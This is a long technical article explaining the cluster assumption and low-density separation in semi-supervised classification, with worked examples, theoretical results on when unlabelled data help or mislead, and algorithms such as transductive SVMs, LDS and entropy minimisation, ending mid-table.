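# The cluster assumption, low-density separation and interpolation between clusters in classification

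## What the cluster assumption and low-density separation say

The cluster assumption in machine learning is that examples in the same dense group usually belong to the same category. Low-density separation is the related assumption that the border between categories should run where examples are rare. Both come from semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns to sort things from a few examples with known categories and many more without. They are also relevant to mixup, a training method that averages pairs of examples and their labels.

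A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image or a row of a table, and assigns it a label y from a fixed set of classes. The density p(x) measures how common inputs like x are, whatever their class, and the label probability p(y|x) is the chance that an input at x has label y. A classifier divides the input space into regions by predicted class, and the borders between these regions form its decision boundary. A cluster is a region of high density surrounded by low density. A void is the sparse or empty space between two clusters.

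Labels usually cost more to obtain than inputs. Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, gives the example of working out what a protein does in a cell. The definitive method at the time was to grow a crystal of the protein and determine its structure with X-rays. Laboratories could measure many of the protein's other features cheaply and on a large scale, so a researcher would have thousands of inputs and a handful of labels.

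### When unlabelled inputs can help

van Engelen and Hoos (2019), in *A survey on semi-supervised learning*, illustrate the possible gain with two bell-shaped clouds of 100 points, one cloud per class, and a single labelled point in each. A method that looks only at the two labelled points will most likely draw its boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the segment that joins them. In their picture that line falls far from the best one. The outline of the two clouds, which needs no labels, shows roughly where the best one is.

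An unlabelled input gives information about p(x) but none directly about p(y|x). Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) therefore state in *Semi-Supervised Learning* that unlabelled data can improve a classifier only if knowing p(x) helps to infer p(y|x). When it doesn't, unlabelled data bring no improvement and may even mislead the learner.

Seeger derives the condition from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a model has parameters θ for p(y|x) and μ for p(x), and that the prior treats θ and μ as independent. The probability of the whole dataset then splits into the probability of the known labels given their inputs, which depends only on θ, and the probability of all the inputs, labelled or not, which depends only on μ. Extra unlabelled inputs therefore improve the estimate of μ but don't change beliefs about θ. For unlabelled data to help with classification, the model has to link θ and μ, and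 the cluster assumption is one such link.

van Engelen and Hoos conclude that without a link it is impossible for unlabelled data to improve predictions. That is slightly too strong. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, point out that the error rate of a classifier is an average over p(x), so p(x) matters even when it carries no information about the labels. A classifier that can only draw straight lines, for example, may have to be wrong somewhere, and p(x) shows where mistakes would affect few inputs.

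The direction of cause and effect also matters. Mey and Loog relay an argument by Schölkopf and co-workers that if the inputs cause the label, as risk factors cause an illness, the distribution of inputs carries no information about how they produce the label. If the label causes the inputs, as an illness causes symptoms, the distribution of inputs does carry information about how they relate to the label, because the sick and the healthy each have their own pattern of symptoms. Many datasets contain both causes and effects of the label. For these, *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) proposes that class boundaries should lie where the effects are improbable given the causes, instead of where the joint density of all the features is low.

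### The four assumptions

Chapelle and colleagues set out four assumptions that connect inputs to labels, or at least make the connection easier to learn:

- Smoothness: if two inputs are close, their outputs should be close.
- Semi-supervised smoothness: if two inputs in a high-density region are close, their outputs should be close.
- The cluster assumption: points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class.
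- The manifold assumption: data with many dimensions lie roughly on a surface with few.

All supervised learning needs some version of plain smoothness, because without it a finite training set would give no guidance about new inputs. The semi-supervised version also accounts for density, letting the label change faster where data are sparse but keeping it steady where they are dense. If a dense trail of points connects two distant inputs, each point should share its neighbour's label, so the two inputs should probably share a label too. Chapelle and colleagues treat the cluster assumption as the special case of semi-supervised smoothness for classification, where a cluster is a set of points that short curves can connect without leaving high-density regions.

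The manifold assumption differs because, as worded here, it concerns the shape of the data and not the labels. Photographs of one face turning from left to right have thousands of pixel values, yet they vary along something close to a single curve, and a learner's task is much easier if it measures distance along that curve instead of across the whole pixel space. Mey and Loog warn that other researchers use the same name for a claim about labels, namely that p(y|x) is similar at points that are close along the manifold, which is essentially the cluster assumption.

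A class doesn't have to form a single cluster. Chapelle and colleagues state that the cluster assumption only rules out, for the most part, two classes inside one cluster. In *Cluster Kernels for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chapelle, Weston and Schölkopf trained classifiers to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in the USPS collection, so each class contained five digits and plausibly five or more clusters. With 40 labelled examples and the remaining training digits unlabelled, a standard support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, misclassified 17.8% of test digits. A version that used the unlabelled digits to shrink distances inside clusters misclassified 14.9%. Its error also had a local minimum when the method kept ten dimensions of cluster structure, matching the number of digits rather than the number of classes.

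Some later accounts drop this allowance. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) matches each cluster to one of the output classes and requires two points on either side of a low-density region to have distant outputs. Chapelle and colleagues had written only that such outputs "need not be close". Under the stronger reading, a 0 and a 3 would have to receive different labels in the USPS task, although both belong to the class "0 to 4". The weaker reading fits real classes, and it allows two clusters separated by a low-density region to have the same label or different ones.

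Chapelle and colleagues defend the cluster assumption by arguing that people would seem unlikely to have divided objects into different classes if those objects formed a densely populated continuum. This argument is plausible for digits or animals, but much weaker for classes defined by a cut-off, such as pass and fail in an examination, where many marks may well lie close to the cut-off. Seeger doubted that the assumption holds everywhere in a dataset, and suggested that even a few labels might reveal a cluster that needs splitting.

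### Where the terms come from

An older, related assumption comes from information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. In *Automatic Classification*, a chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, C. J. van Rijsbergen gave the name "Cluster Hypothesis" to the statement that "closely associated documents tend to be relevant to the same requests". His test compares the distribution of similarities between all pairs of documents that are both relevant to a request with the distribution for all pairs in which only one is relevant. The further apart the two distributions are, the better the hypothesis fits the collection. He cited promising results from earlier work, including Jardine and van Rijsbergen's *The use of hierarchic clustering in information retrieval* (1971).

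In machine learning, Seeger's report, which circulated from 2001, used the phrase "cluster assumption" for the idea that two points should have the same label if a path between them passes only through regions of relatively high p(x). The USPS paper of 2002 adopted this path wording and restated it in terms of the decision boundary. In 2005, Chapelle and Zien put the boundary version in the title of their paper, *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*. They called the cluster assumption "key" to successful semi-supervised learning and built three algorithms on it. The 2006 book shortened both statements to the forms that surveys still repeat.

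### Whether the two assumptions are equivalent

Low-density separation is the requirement, in the book's wording, that "the decision boundary should lie in a low-density region". Chapelle and colleagues illustrate it with the task of telling a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. An input exactly on the boundary would be halfway between the two digits, most likely a very elongated zero. People rarely write that shape, so the boundary runs through a nearly empty part of the input space.

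They regard the two assumptions as equivalent because each fails when the other does. If the boundary passes through a high-density region, it cuts a cluster in two and leaves points of different classes in the same cluster, which violates the cluster assumption. If many points of different classes share a cluster, any boundary between those classes has to cut the cluster and so pass through a high-density region, which violates low-density separation. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (2015) also presents the assumptions as two forms of one statement.

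The argument is sound, but only if "cluster" and "high-density region" mean the same thing and there is a sharp line between high and low density. In *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, Rigollet found Seeger's wording too loose for mathematics because it gives no threshold for "relatively high". He fixed a threshold, defined the clusters as the connected pieces of the region where density exceeds it, and required the more probable class to be the same throughout each piece. *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) still defines a cluster as a connected region of high density, with a slightly stronger condition on the labels.

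Whether the cluster assumption holds can depend on the density threshold used to define clusters. Suppose two equally common classes on a line each follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and their centres are 3 units apart. By symmetry, the best boundary is the midpoint, where the density is about 0.13, compared with about 0.20 at either centre. With a threshold of 0.15, the data form two clusters, each with a different majority class, and the assumption holds. With a threshold of 0.10, the same data form a single cluster with the best boundary through its middle, and the assumption fails. If the centres are less than 2 units apart, the density has no dip between them, and the best boundary is at the densest point.

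Overlap of this sort can affect which classifiers work best. *Semi-supervised Classification for Noisy Functional Data with Application to Astronomical Spectra* (2026) compares classifiers on four kinds of simulated data. Methods that measure distance along dense paths did best under nearly all settings on the three kinds that obeyed the assumption. On the fourth, a Gaussian model whose best boundary lies outside any low-density region, two competing methods did better.

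The two statements also differ when labels are noisy. Suppose every point in a cluster has a 60% chance of belonging to class A and a 40% chance of belonging to class B. Class A is more likely throughout the cluster, so no boundary crosses it and low-density separation holds. Yet two points from the cluster share a class only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the claim that they are likely to share a class is only weakly true. *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality with Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (2020) makes the general point that low-density separation does not indicate how noisy the labels are.

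This looseness lets researchers relate the two assumptions in different ways. Mey and Loog call low-density separation a specific instance of the cluster assumption, because high density is only one way to define which points belong together. Cabannes, Bietti and Balestriero (2022), in *On Minimal Variations for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, reserve the cluster assumption for classes with no data between them, and treat low-density separation as the relaxed version for large or poorly curated datasets in which the gaps have partly filled in. These disagreements are mostly about definitions, but the choice of formulation can still affect results because different formulations suggest different algorithms. In the USPS experiment, a method that implemented low-density separation directly, by pushing the boundary away from unlabelled points, had an error rate of 17.6%, hardly better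 than ignoring those points. Chapelle and colleagues suspected that the cause was stray points or a search that had stopped at a poor solution.

Whether data form clusters, and whether a low-density region separates two classes, always depends on how the data are represented and how distance is measured. Van Engelen and Hoos argue that the chosen notion of similarity, which is often left unstated, determines what counts as a cluster, and they note that the straight-line distance between pixel values is rarely a good guide for images. Seeger held that any structure found in data depends on the features that describe the examples and the distance that relates them. In the earlier example of two bell curves, replacing each value with the fraction of the data below it preserves the order of the points, their labels and the accuracy of the best classifier, but it makes the density flat, leaving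 no clusters and no low-density region.

### Mixup and the space between clusters

Ordinary training fits a model to the original labelled examples, and only to those. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, observed that it monitors a model's behaviour at a finite set of points, and proposed to train on blends of examples as well. Their method draws two labelled examples at random, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and forms

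mixed input = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

mixed label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Each original label has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so mixing two examples from different classes gives a soft label that splits a total of 1 between those classes. Mixup draws the mixing weight from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when α = 1. As α approaches 0, the weights concentrate near 0 and 1, so each mixed example is nearly identical to one of the originals and mixup approaches ordinary training.

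For example, suppose each handwritten digit is reduced to three pixels in a row across its middle, with 1 for ink and 0 for blank paper. A 0 has ink at both sides and none in the centre, so it reads (1, 0, 1), and a 1 reads (0, 1, 0). With λ = 0.7 on the 0, the mixed input is (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) and the soft label is 0.7 for "0" and 0.3 for "1". The result looks like a faint 1 printed over a somewhat stronger 0. This image differs from the elongated zero that Chapelle and colleagues had in mind, but both lie between the two digits and nobody would write either.

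Because the pairs are random, some blends combine two points from one cluster, while others combine points from different clusters and may fall in the void between them. The cluster assumption gives little guidance about the void, and Rigollet remarks that his version covers only the dense regions. Low-density separation only allows the predicted class to change in the void. If the void between a cluster of cats and a cluster of dogs is 10 units wide, one classifier could give "cat" a probability of 100% up to the midpoint and 0% beyond it, while another could lower the probability by 10 percentage points with every unit. Both place the decision boundary at the midpoint and satisfy the two assumptions equally well. Mixup pushes a model towards the gradual version, but the assumptions alone don't establish whether this gives better predictions inside the void or for the real inputs on either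 side.

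## What theorems show about when the assumption helps

Theorems about semi-supervised learning usually bound the excess error, which is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. They describe how quickly it shrinks as the numbers of labelled examples, n, and unlabelled examples, m, increase. Mey and Loog sort these results by the strength of their assumptions. With no special assumption, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many labels. Weak assumptions about how inputs relate to labels can save a constant factor but leave this rate unchanged. Strong assumptions, including the cluster assumption, can make the excess error fall exponentially.

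### Why a few labels can be enough

The classic exponential result is from Castelli and Cover's *On the exponential value of labeled samples* (1995). They treated p(x) as a mixture of two distributions, one per class, and assumed that p(x) is known exactly, as it would be with unlimited unlabelled data. The mixture also has to be identifiable, meaning that only one pair of class distributions, in only one proportion, could have produced it. For example, a mixture of two different bell curves is identifiable if both components are known to be bell curves. If the components can have any shape, a flat density between 0 and 1 isn't identifiable, because a cut at any point would split it into two plausible classes.

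If the mixture is identifiable, the learner only has to find out which component corresponds to which class. Every label is evidence about this, and the probability of getting it wrong falls exponentially with the number of labels, n.

A majority vote shows why. Suppose 80% of the points in a cluster belong to one class, so that a randomly chosen label from the cluster names the right class with probability 0.8. The learner gives the whole cluster the class that most of its n labels name. For odd n, the vote goes wrong when more than half of the labels come from the minority class:

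P(wrong) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of n. The probability is 20% with one label, 10.4% with three, 5.8% with five, 1.2% with 11 and 0.1% with 21. Going from 11 labels to 21 cuts the risk about twelvefold, whereas at the 1/√n rate it would fall by little more than a quarter.

A wrong vote raises the error rate in the cluster from 20% to 80%, so the expected excess error is 0.6 times the probability above. More labels cannot reduce the error rate below 20%. The probability of a wrong vote falls more slowly when the cluster is closer to evenly split between the classes. If the majority class had only 51% of the points, the learner would need nearly 6,800 labels to reduce that probability to 5%, although a wrong vote would then add only 2 percentage points to the error rate.

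### Clusters of any shape

Rigollet removed the need to know what form the class distributions take. His version of the assumption defines clusters by a density threshold t that the user chooses. Lowering t brings more of the data into the clusters but makes the assumption stricter, because the clusters grow and may merge.

If p(x) is known, the learner can simply hold a vote in each cluster. The bound on its error depends on a quantity s for each cluster, which is the cluster's share of the data multiplied by the average gap between the probabilities of the two classes there. A cluster with half the data and an 80% majority has s = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. Rigollet proved that

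excess error inside the clusters ≤ 2 × Σ s × exp(−ns²/2)

where the sum runs over the clusters. The bound is loose. For a single cluster that holds all the data, with an 80% majority and 21 labels, it allows an excess error of 2.7 percentage points, while the direct calculation gives about 0.06. Labels also have to reach every cluster. If 40 labels fall at random on ten equally common clusters, as they might in the USPS digit task, any given cluster has a 1.5% chance of getting none.

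In practice the learner has to find the clusters from the m unlabelled points. Rigollet's method has three steps:

1. Estimate the density, and keep the region where the estimate exceeds t by a small safety margin. The margin makes the estimated region more likely to fall inside the true one.
2. Remove thin fragments, then merge any pieces that are closer together than 2/log m.
3. Give each resulting cluster the majority class among its labelled points.

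Merging rejoins the pieces of a cluster that a chance gap in the sample has split. It could also join two real clusters, so the theorem requires a fixed minimum distance between them. The merging distance eventually falls below this minimum as m grows. The theorem also excludes clusters with vanishingly thin parts.

Under these conditions, the bound has two terms. One is nearly the same exponential in n as before. The other comes from errors in locating the clusters, and it shrinks only as a power of m. For a density with two derivatives that crosses the threshold at a reasonable slope, the power is 2/(4 + d), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. Halving this term takes 8 times as many unlabelled points in two dimensions, 128 times as many in ten, and about 4.5 quadrillion times as many in 100. Rigollet notes that no method can improve on this rate in the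 worst case. The theorem therefore offers little for raw images, which have hundreds or thousands of pixels, unless another representation reduces them to a few dimensions. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* describes Rigollet's algorithm as hard to implement efficiently and impractical for real problems.

These results cover only errors inside the clusters. Outside them, Rigollet's assumption doesn't constrain the labels, so the learner has to rely on labelled examples alone, and excess error there typically shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n. If a fixed share of the data lies outside the clusters, the total excess error can't shrink faster than that, however many unlabelled points there are. Rigollet suggests marking points outside the clusters as rejected, then either classifying them from labelled data only or leaving them unclassified.

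That share can be large. In the earlier example of two bell curves with centres 3 units apart, a threshold of 0.15 produces two clusters that satisfy the assumption, but about 37% of the data lie outside them. Even the lowest threshold that keeps the clusters apart leaves out about 18%. The points left out include those near the decision boundary, which are the hardest to classify.

### How wide the gap has to be

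Rigollet proved how well his method performs inside the clusters, but he didn't prove that a method using only labels would do worse there. Singh, Nowak and Zhu addressed this comparison in *Unlabeled data* (2008) by asking whether a learner can detect the gap between clusters. In their model, each cluster's density drops abruptly to zero at its edge. The typical spacing in d dimensions is about n^(−1/d) between n labelled points and about m^(−1/d) between m unlabelled points. A learner can detect a gap only if the gap is wide compared with the spacing between points.

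Take a square with sides of length 1, 100 labelled points and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The spacings are about 0.1 and 0.01. If two clusters are 0.3 apart, the labelled points are enough to show the gap, and unlabelled points add little. If they are 0.03 apart, only the unlabelled points show it. At 0.003, neither set does. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but they illustrate the pattern that Singh and colleagues proved:

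| Distance between clusters | Labelled points show the clusters | Unlabelled points show the clusters | Unlabelled data help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap wider than the spacing of labelled points | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap between the two spacings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gap or overlap narrower than the spacing of unlabelled points | No | No | No |
| Overlap wider than the spacing of unlabelled points | Not accurately enough | Yes | Yes |

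The overlapping clusters in the last row have no void between them, but in this model their densities add up where they overlap. p(x) therefore jumps at the edges of the overlap, and enough unlabelled points reveal the jump. The result doesn't apply to two overlapping bell curves, because they have no such edges.

Most of the detailed rates in the paper are for regression, where the target is a number. For a target with two derivatives inside each region, in four dimensions, the squared error with n labels falls as n^(−1/2) when unlabelled data reveal the regions. No method that uses only labels can guarantee better than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 labels, ignoring constants, these rates give errors of 0.01 and 0.1. Singh and colleagues sketch an even larger difference for classification when two clusters have different majority classes. The excess error then falls exponentially in n with unlabelled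 data, compared with n^(−1/d) in d dimensions without them.

These gains again require a huge number of unlabelled points. For an exponential gain in n, m must grow exponentially with n. The regression results assume that m is much larger than n^(2d), which for 100 labels in four dimensions means far more than 10¹⁶ points. The proof requires this many, but a practical method may need far fewer.

The analysis also explains why researchers have read Rigollet's paper in opposite ways. Singh and colleagues cite it as a pessimistic result, in which unlabelled data don't improve the rate, while Rigollet presents fast rates as his main achievement. He obtained those rates only inside the clusters. For any fixed gap, a learner that keeps collecting labels will eventually have enough to detect the gap without unlabelled data. A rate describes how error changes as the number of labels grows without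 limit, so it may not reflect an advantage that exists at 100 labels but has disappeared by 100,000.

### Limits without a link between inputs and labels

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked what a learner gains from knowing p(x) perfectly if it assumes nothing about how p(x) relates to the labels. In their simplest case, the input is a single number and an unknown cut-off separates the two classes without noise. To reach an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 300 labels are enough for a learner that ignores p(x), and 185 for one that knows it. The learner that knows p(x) places its cut-off at the point that halves the probability between the nearest examples of the two classes. As the required confidence rises, the ratio between the two label counts approaches 2, and no use of p(x) can do substantially better.

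The proof uses the same rescaling that flattened the two bell curves earlier. A cut-off remains a cut-off after rescaling, so the problem is equally hard for every smooth density. Even two obvious clusters in p(x) therefore don't help if the cut-off could just as well lie in the middle of one.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that, for any set of candidate rules, knowing p(x) reduces the number of labelled examples needed by at most a constant factor. According to Mey and Loog, *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) proved a slightly weaker version for noise-free labels and rules of limited complexity. But *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) showed that, for rules that predict the label by copying one of many yes/no features, this factor can grow without limit as the number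 of features increases. The paper also showed that there is essentially no reduction when every possible labelling is allowed.

The conjecture is false for rules of unlimited complexity. Darnstädt and colleagues constructed a task in which the label equals one unknown feature out of infinitely many. The learner can use unlabelled data to find the features that are almost always "no" and discard the rules based on them with little added error. Without that information, no finite number of labels is enough for every distribution in the task. Mey and Loog consider another example, by Niyogi, in which the inputs lie on a closed loop in the plane and each class occupies one stretch of it. A learner given the loop only has to find the two points where the class changes. Without it, the learner has to consider every loop that passes through the labelled points.

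For regression, Lafferty and Wasserman, in *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression*, examined the assumption that the target is very smooth wherever p(x) is high. A popular family of methods applies this assumption by penalising differences between predictions at nearby points, labelled or not. They proved that these methods converge at the same rate as ordinary smoothing of the labelled points, n^(−4/(4+D)) for n labels and D input dimensions. With 16 dimensions, halving the error takes 32 times as many labels under either approach.

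Unlabelled data didn't improve the rate under the manifold assumption either. If the data lie on a four-dimensional surface inside those 16 dimensions, halving the error takes only about four times as many labels, but ordinary methods achieve this without unlabelled data by trying several smoothing widths and keeping the one that predicts held-out labels best. This is consistent with the loop example, because Lafferty and Wasserman assume a smooth target, while Niyogi allows loops so convoluted that a learner without p(x) fails.

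Lafferty and Wasserman did get faster rates when they specified how p(x) and the target are related. For instance, if the two have exactly the same curvature everywhere, a learner that knows p(x) can correct the main bias of ordinary smoothing. In 16 dimensions, halving the error then takes eight times as many labels instead of 32 times as many. An exact match is implausible in real data, and Lafferty and Wasserman suggest a more flexible relationship whose parameters the learner would estimate. They concluded that semi-supervised methods often work, but that the usual explanations for their success are probably wrong.

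Even Rigollet's version of the cluster assumption may reduce the need for labels less than the exponential bounds suggest. Ben-David and colleagues argue that under this assumption, a learner without unlabelled data needs at most about d times as many labels as one with it. They consider the worst case, which includes clusters where the majority class makes up only 51% of the points. There, s is close to zero and Rigollet's exponential bound hardly falls as labels are added. Their argument also has a gap, because it assumes that flat-sided cells, one per cluster, can separate the clusters. Two interlocking crescents can each be a connected high-density region, but no two such cells can separate them.

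### When unlabelled data mislead

A learner can also lose accuracy by putting the boundary where p(x) is lowest, even when each class forms a single hump. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes that follow bell curves, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other centred at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The best cut is at about 1.66, where the curves cross, and it misclassifies 8.5% of points. The density is lowest at about 2.36, because the narrow curve falls away faster than the wide one, and a cut there misclassifies 10.7%. (The paper's figures are 0.17 and 0.21 because they add the two classes' error rates instead of averaging them.) In a more extreme example, the lowest-density cut has twice the error of the best one. Ignoring the unlabelled points and fitting a cut-off to enough labelled ones would avoid the mistake in both cases.

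Fabio Cozman and Ira Cohen, in a chapter of the book edited by Chapelle and colleagues, describe a related danger for methods that model the whole distribution of inputs and labels. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, more data, labelled or unlabelled, reduce the expected error. If it can't, the two kinds of data may lead it to different answers, because a fit to labelled data depends on how inputs relate to classes, while a fit to unlabelled data depends only on how well the model describes the inputs. When m is large enough, the unlabelled data dominate the fit.

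They illustrate this with the invented task of predicting a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained little weight. Half of the babies are boys, and 90% of boys' mothers crave chocolate, compared with 20% of girls' mothers. Weight gain depends only on craving: 20% of the mothers who crave chocolate gain little weight, compared with 70% of those who don't. The best rule predicts a boy if the mother craved chocolate and a girl otherwise, and it is wrong 15% of the time.

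Now suppose the learner uses naive Bayes, a model that treats the features as unrelated within each class. From labelled data, it would estimate that 25% of the mothers of boys and 60% of the mothers of girls gain little weight. Both figures are correct, and the model then makes the same predictions as the best rule, even though its assumption is false. Suppose instead that the relation between craving and sex is given, and the model has to learn about weight from unlimited unlabelled records. Craving and weight are strongly associated in these records, and the model can account for this only through the baby's sex. It therefore exaggerates the difference in weight gain between the two groups of mothers, and its best fit puts the figures at 7% and 78%. It now predicts a girl whenever the mother gained little weight, even if she craved chocolate, and its error rate rises to 22%.

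Cozman and Cohen saw the same effect in experiments. More unlabelled examples reduced the error of naive Bayes when the generated data satisfied its assumptions, but could increase it when the features depended on one another. On Adult, a standard tabular benchmark, unlabelled data improved a classifier trained with 30 labelled examples but worsened one trained with many more labelled examples. With only 30 labels, the initial estimates are so poor that even biased information can improve them.

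No general guarantee rules out such losses. Mey and Loog report that Krijthe and Loog showed, for a broad family of classifiers and under mild conditions, that some labelling of the unlabelled points always makes the semi-supervised classifier do worse on those points than the supervised one.

### Checking the assumption on real data

The positive theorems show that a few labels are enough if the labels follow the clusters and the learner can find the clusters. No theorem can establish that the labels in a particular dataset follow the clusters. Ben-David and colleagues regard the lack of a reliable way to check this as a serious weakness of semi-supervised learning, and *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* makes the same point about datasets with few labels.

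Checking the assumption can take more labels than the method saves. Suppose a fifth of the points in a cluster form a pocket from another class. Five random labels from the cluster all miss the pocket 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Getting that chance below 5% takes 14 labels per cluster, or 140 for ten clusters, and someone who has 140 labels may not need the cluster assumption. Noise makes the check harder, because a few labels from another class could come from a pocket or from classes that are mixed throughout the cluster. The same problem arises with Rigollet's threshold. A learner could lower t until the clusters stop being pure enough, but would need labelled data to tell when that happens, and Rigollet warns that the resulting bounds would be much worse.

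## Experiments on data built to obey or break the assumption

It is hard to tell from a few labels whether real classes follow clusters, but researchers who generate their own data can choose whether they do. Such datasets have been a standard test for algorithms that move the decision boundary away from unlabelled points, such as the transductive support vector machine, LDS and entropy minimisation.

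### The transductive support vector machine

A standard support vector machine (SVM) gives each input a score t = w · x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The sign of the score is the predicted class, y = +1 or −1, and the boundary is where t = 0. The strip where t lies between −1 and 1 is the margin, which widens as the weights shrink. A transductive SVM, an idea of Vladimir Vapnik's, tries to keep unlabelled points out of the margin too. It minimises

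½|w|² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yt) + C* × Σ max(0, 1 − |t|)

The first term favours a wide margin. The second is a sum over the labelled points and penalises any point inside the margin or on the wrong side of it. The third is a sum over the unlabelled points. Because these points have no labels, it penalises them only for lying inside the margin, by up to C* for a point exactly on the boundary. The third term is therefore large when the boundary passes through a dense region, where many points fall inside the margin, and small or zero when it passes through a region with few or no points.

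*Minimum Density Hyperplanes* connects wide margins to low density. It estimates p(x) by placing a small bell curve on every data point, then looks for the flat boundary with the least total density along it. As the bell curves become narrower, this boundary converges to the one with the widest margin. The paper also cites a warning from Ben-David and colleagues that, with more than one input dimension, requiring an empty margin doesn't reliably lead to the boundary with the lowest true density, even with unlimited data. A method has to allow some points inside the margin, as the formula above does when C* is finite.

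Low density alone is also too weak a requirement, because a boundary beyond the edge of the data meets it. Thorsten Joachims notes in a chapter of the book edited by Chapelle and colleagues that in text classification, putting every unlabelled document in one class typically gives a wider margin than any other labelling. Practical methods therefore fix the share of unlabelled points assigned to each class, usually by copying the proportions among the labelled points. With few labels, this share can be badly wrong. Ten random labels from two equally common classes split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

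The harder problem is that the objective is non-convex, so it can have several separate low points. An unlabelled point adds nothing to the objective at a score of −1 or +1, but adds C* at 0. To move the boundary from one side of a point to the other, an algorithm has to pass through worse solutions, and a search that accepts only improvements may never get there. Trying every labelling is impossible for all but tiny datasets, since 100 unlabelled points have about 10³⁰ possible labellings. Joachims's widely used program, SVMlight, starts with the labels that a standard SVM predicts and swaps pairs of them whenever this lowers the objective. It also starts with a small C* and raises it gradually, so that the unlabelled points have little influence at first. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, which *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines* (Chapelle, Sindhwani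 and Keerthi, 2008) compares in a common experimental setting.

Poor optimization can make the cluster assumption look wrong. In *Branch and Bound for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi computed the exact optimum on small datasets. Their algorithm labels the unlabelled points one at a time and abandons a partial labelling once its objective value exceeds that of the best complete labelling found so far. They tested it on photographs of three similar cars, with 72 views of each car and two labelled views per car. The exact solution made no errors, while five approximate methods for the same kind of objective misclassified between 47.5% and 60.6% of the images. The exact solution also made no errors on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, where the approximate methods failed too. The low-density objective suited both problems, but the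 usual algorithms didn't find its minimum. Exact search is practical only for up to a couple of hundred points, so most published results for transductive SVMs depend both on whether the assumption holds and on how well an approximate search worked.

### Path distances and LDS

Chapelle and Zien made the search easier by changing the distances between points before looking for a boundary. Their path distance is short between points that a dense trail connects and long between points on opposite sides of a void. A path can hop between any data points, labelled or not, and a hop of ordinary length d costs exp(ρd) − 1, where ρ is a setting. The algorithm finds the cheapest path between two points and converts its cost back into a distance:

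path distance = (1/ρ) × log(1 + total cost of the hops)

The penalty for a hop grows exponentially with its length, so several short hops have a smaller total penalty than one long hop over the same distance. Suppose two points are 4 units apart in a cluster, with other points at every unit between them. With ρ = 1, four short hops have a total penalty of 6.9, and the path distance is 2.1. If the space between the two points is empty, a single hop has a penalty of 53.6, and the path distance is 4. With ρ = 4, the distance within the cluster falls to 1.3, while the distance across the empty space is still 4. As ρ approaches 0, path distances approach ordinary distances. As ρ grows, the path distance between two points approaches the length of the longest hop on the path whose longest hop is shortest.

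The full algorithm, called LDS for "low density separation", uses these distances to place the points in a new space where clusters are more compact, then trains a transductive SVM there. To make the search smoother, it replaces the pointed penalty for unlabelled points with a rounded one, exp(−3t²), and uses gradient descent while gradually increasing the weight of the unlabelled points.

### Entropy minimisation

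Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, applied low-density separation to classifiers that output probabilities. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities pₖ is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1. Training minimises the usual loss on the labelled points plus λ times the total entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled ones, where λ is a penalty weight unrelated to mixup's mixing weight. Predictions are most uncertain near the boundary, so the penalty falls when the boundary moves to where there are few unlabelled points.

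Entropy minimisation needs no estimate of p(x), but it needs a limit on how sharply predictions can change. A sufficiently flexible classifier could be confident at every data point and still switch classes in the narrow gaps between neighbours in the same cluster, so Grandvalet and Bengio added a smoothness penalty. In their later chapter for the 2006 book, they proved that if a flat boundary can separate the labelled classes, then as the limit on the weights is relaxed, the best solution approaches the one with the widest margin over all points. This makes entropy minimisation closely related to the transductive SVM, and it has the same problem with local minima.

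### Clusters with matching and mismatched labels

Chapelle and Zien tested LDS on two constructed datasets, each with 550 points drawn from two bell-shaped clouds, 50 of them labelled. In g50c, which has 50 dimensions, each cloud is a class, and the clouds overlap just enough that the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time. In g10n, which has ten dimensions, the true boundary passes through the centres of both clouds, so each cloud contains both classes and the boundary crosses the densest regions. They also used three real datasets, Coil20 (photographs of 20 objects from 72 angles, with 40 labels), Text (messages from two computing newsgroups, with 50 labels) and Uspst (handwritten digits, with 50 labels).

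The table gives the percentage of errors on the unlabelled points. Two columns give the results for each half of LDS on its own. The "manifold method" is a competing algorithm that builds a graph of neighbouring points and favours predictions that vary smoothly along it.

| Dataset | Standard SVM | Path distance only | Transductive SVM only (smoothed) | LDS | Manifold method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
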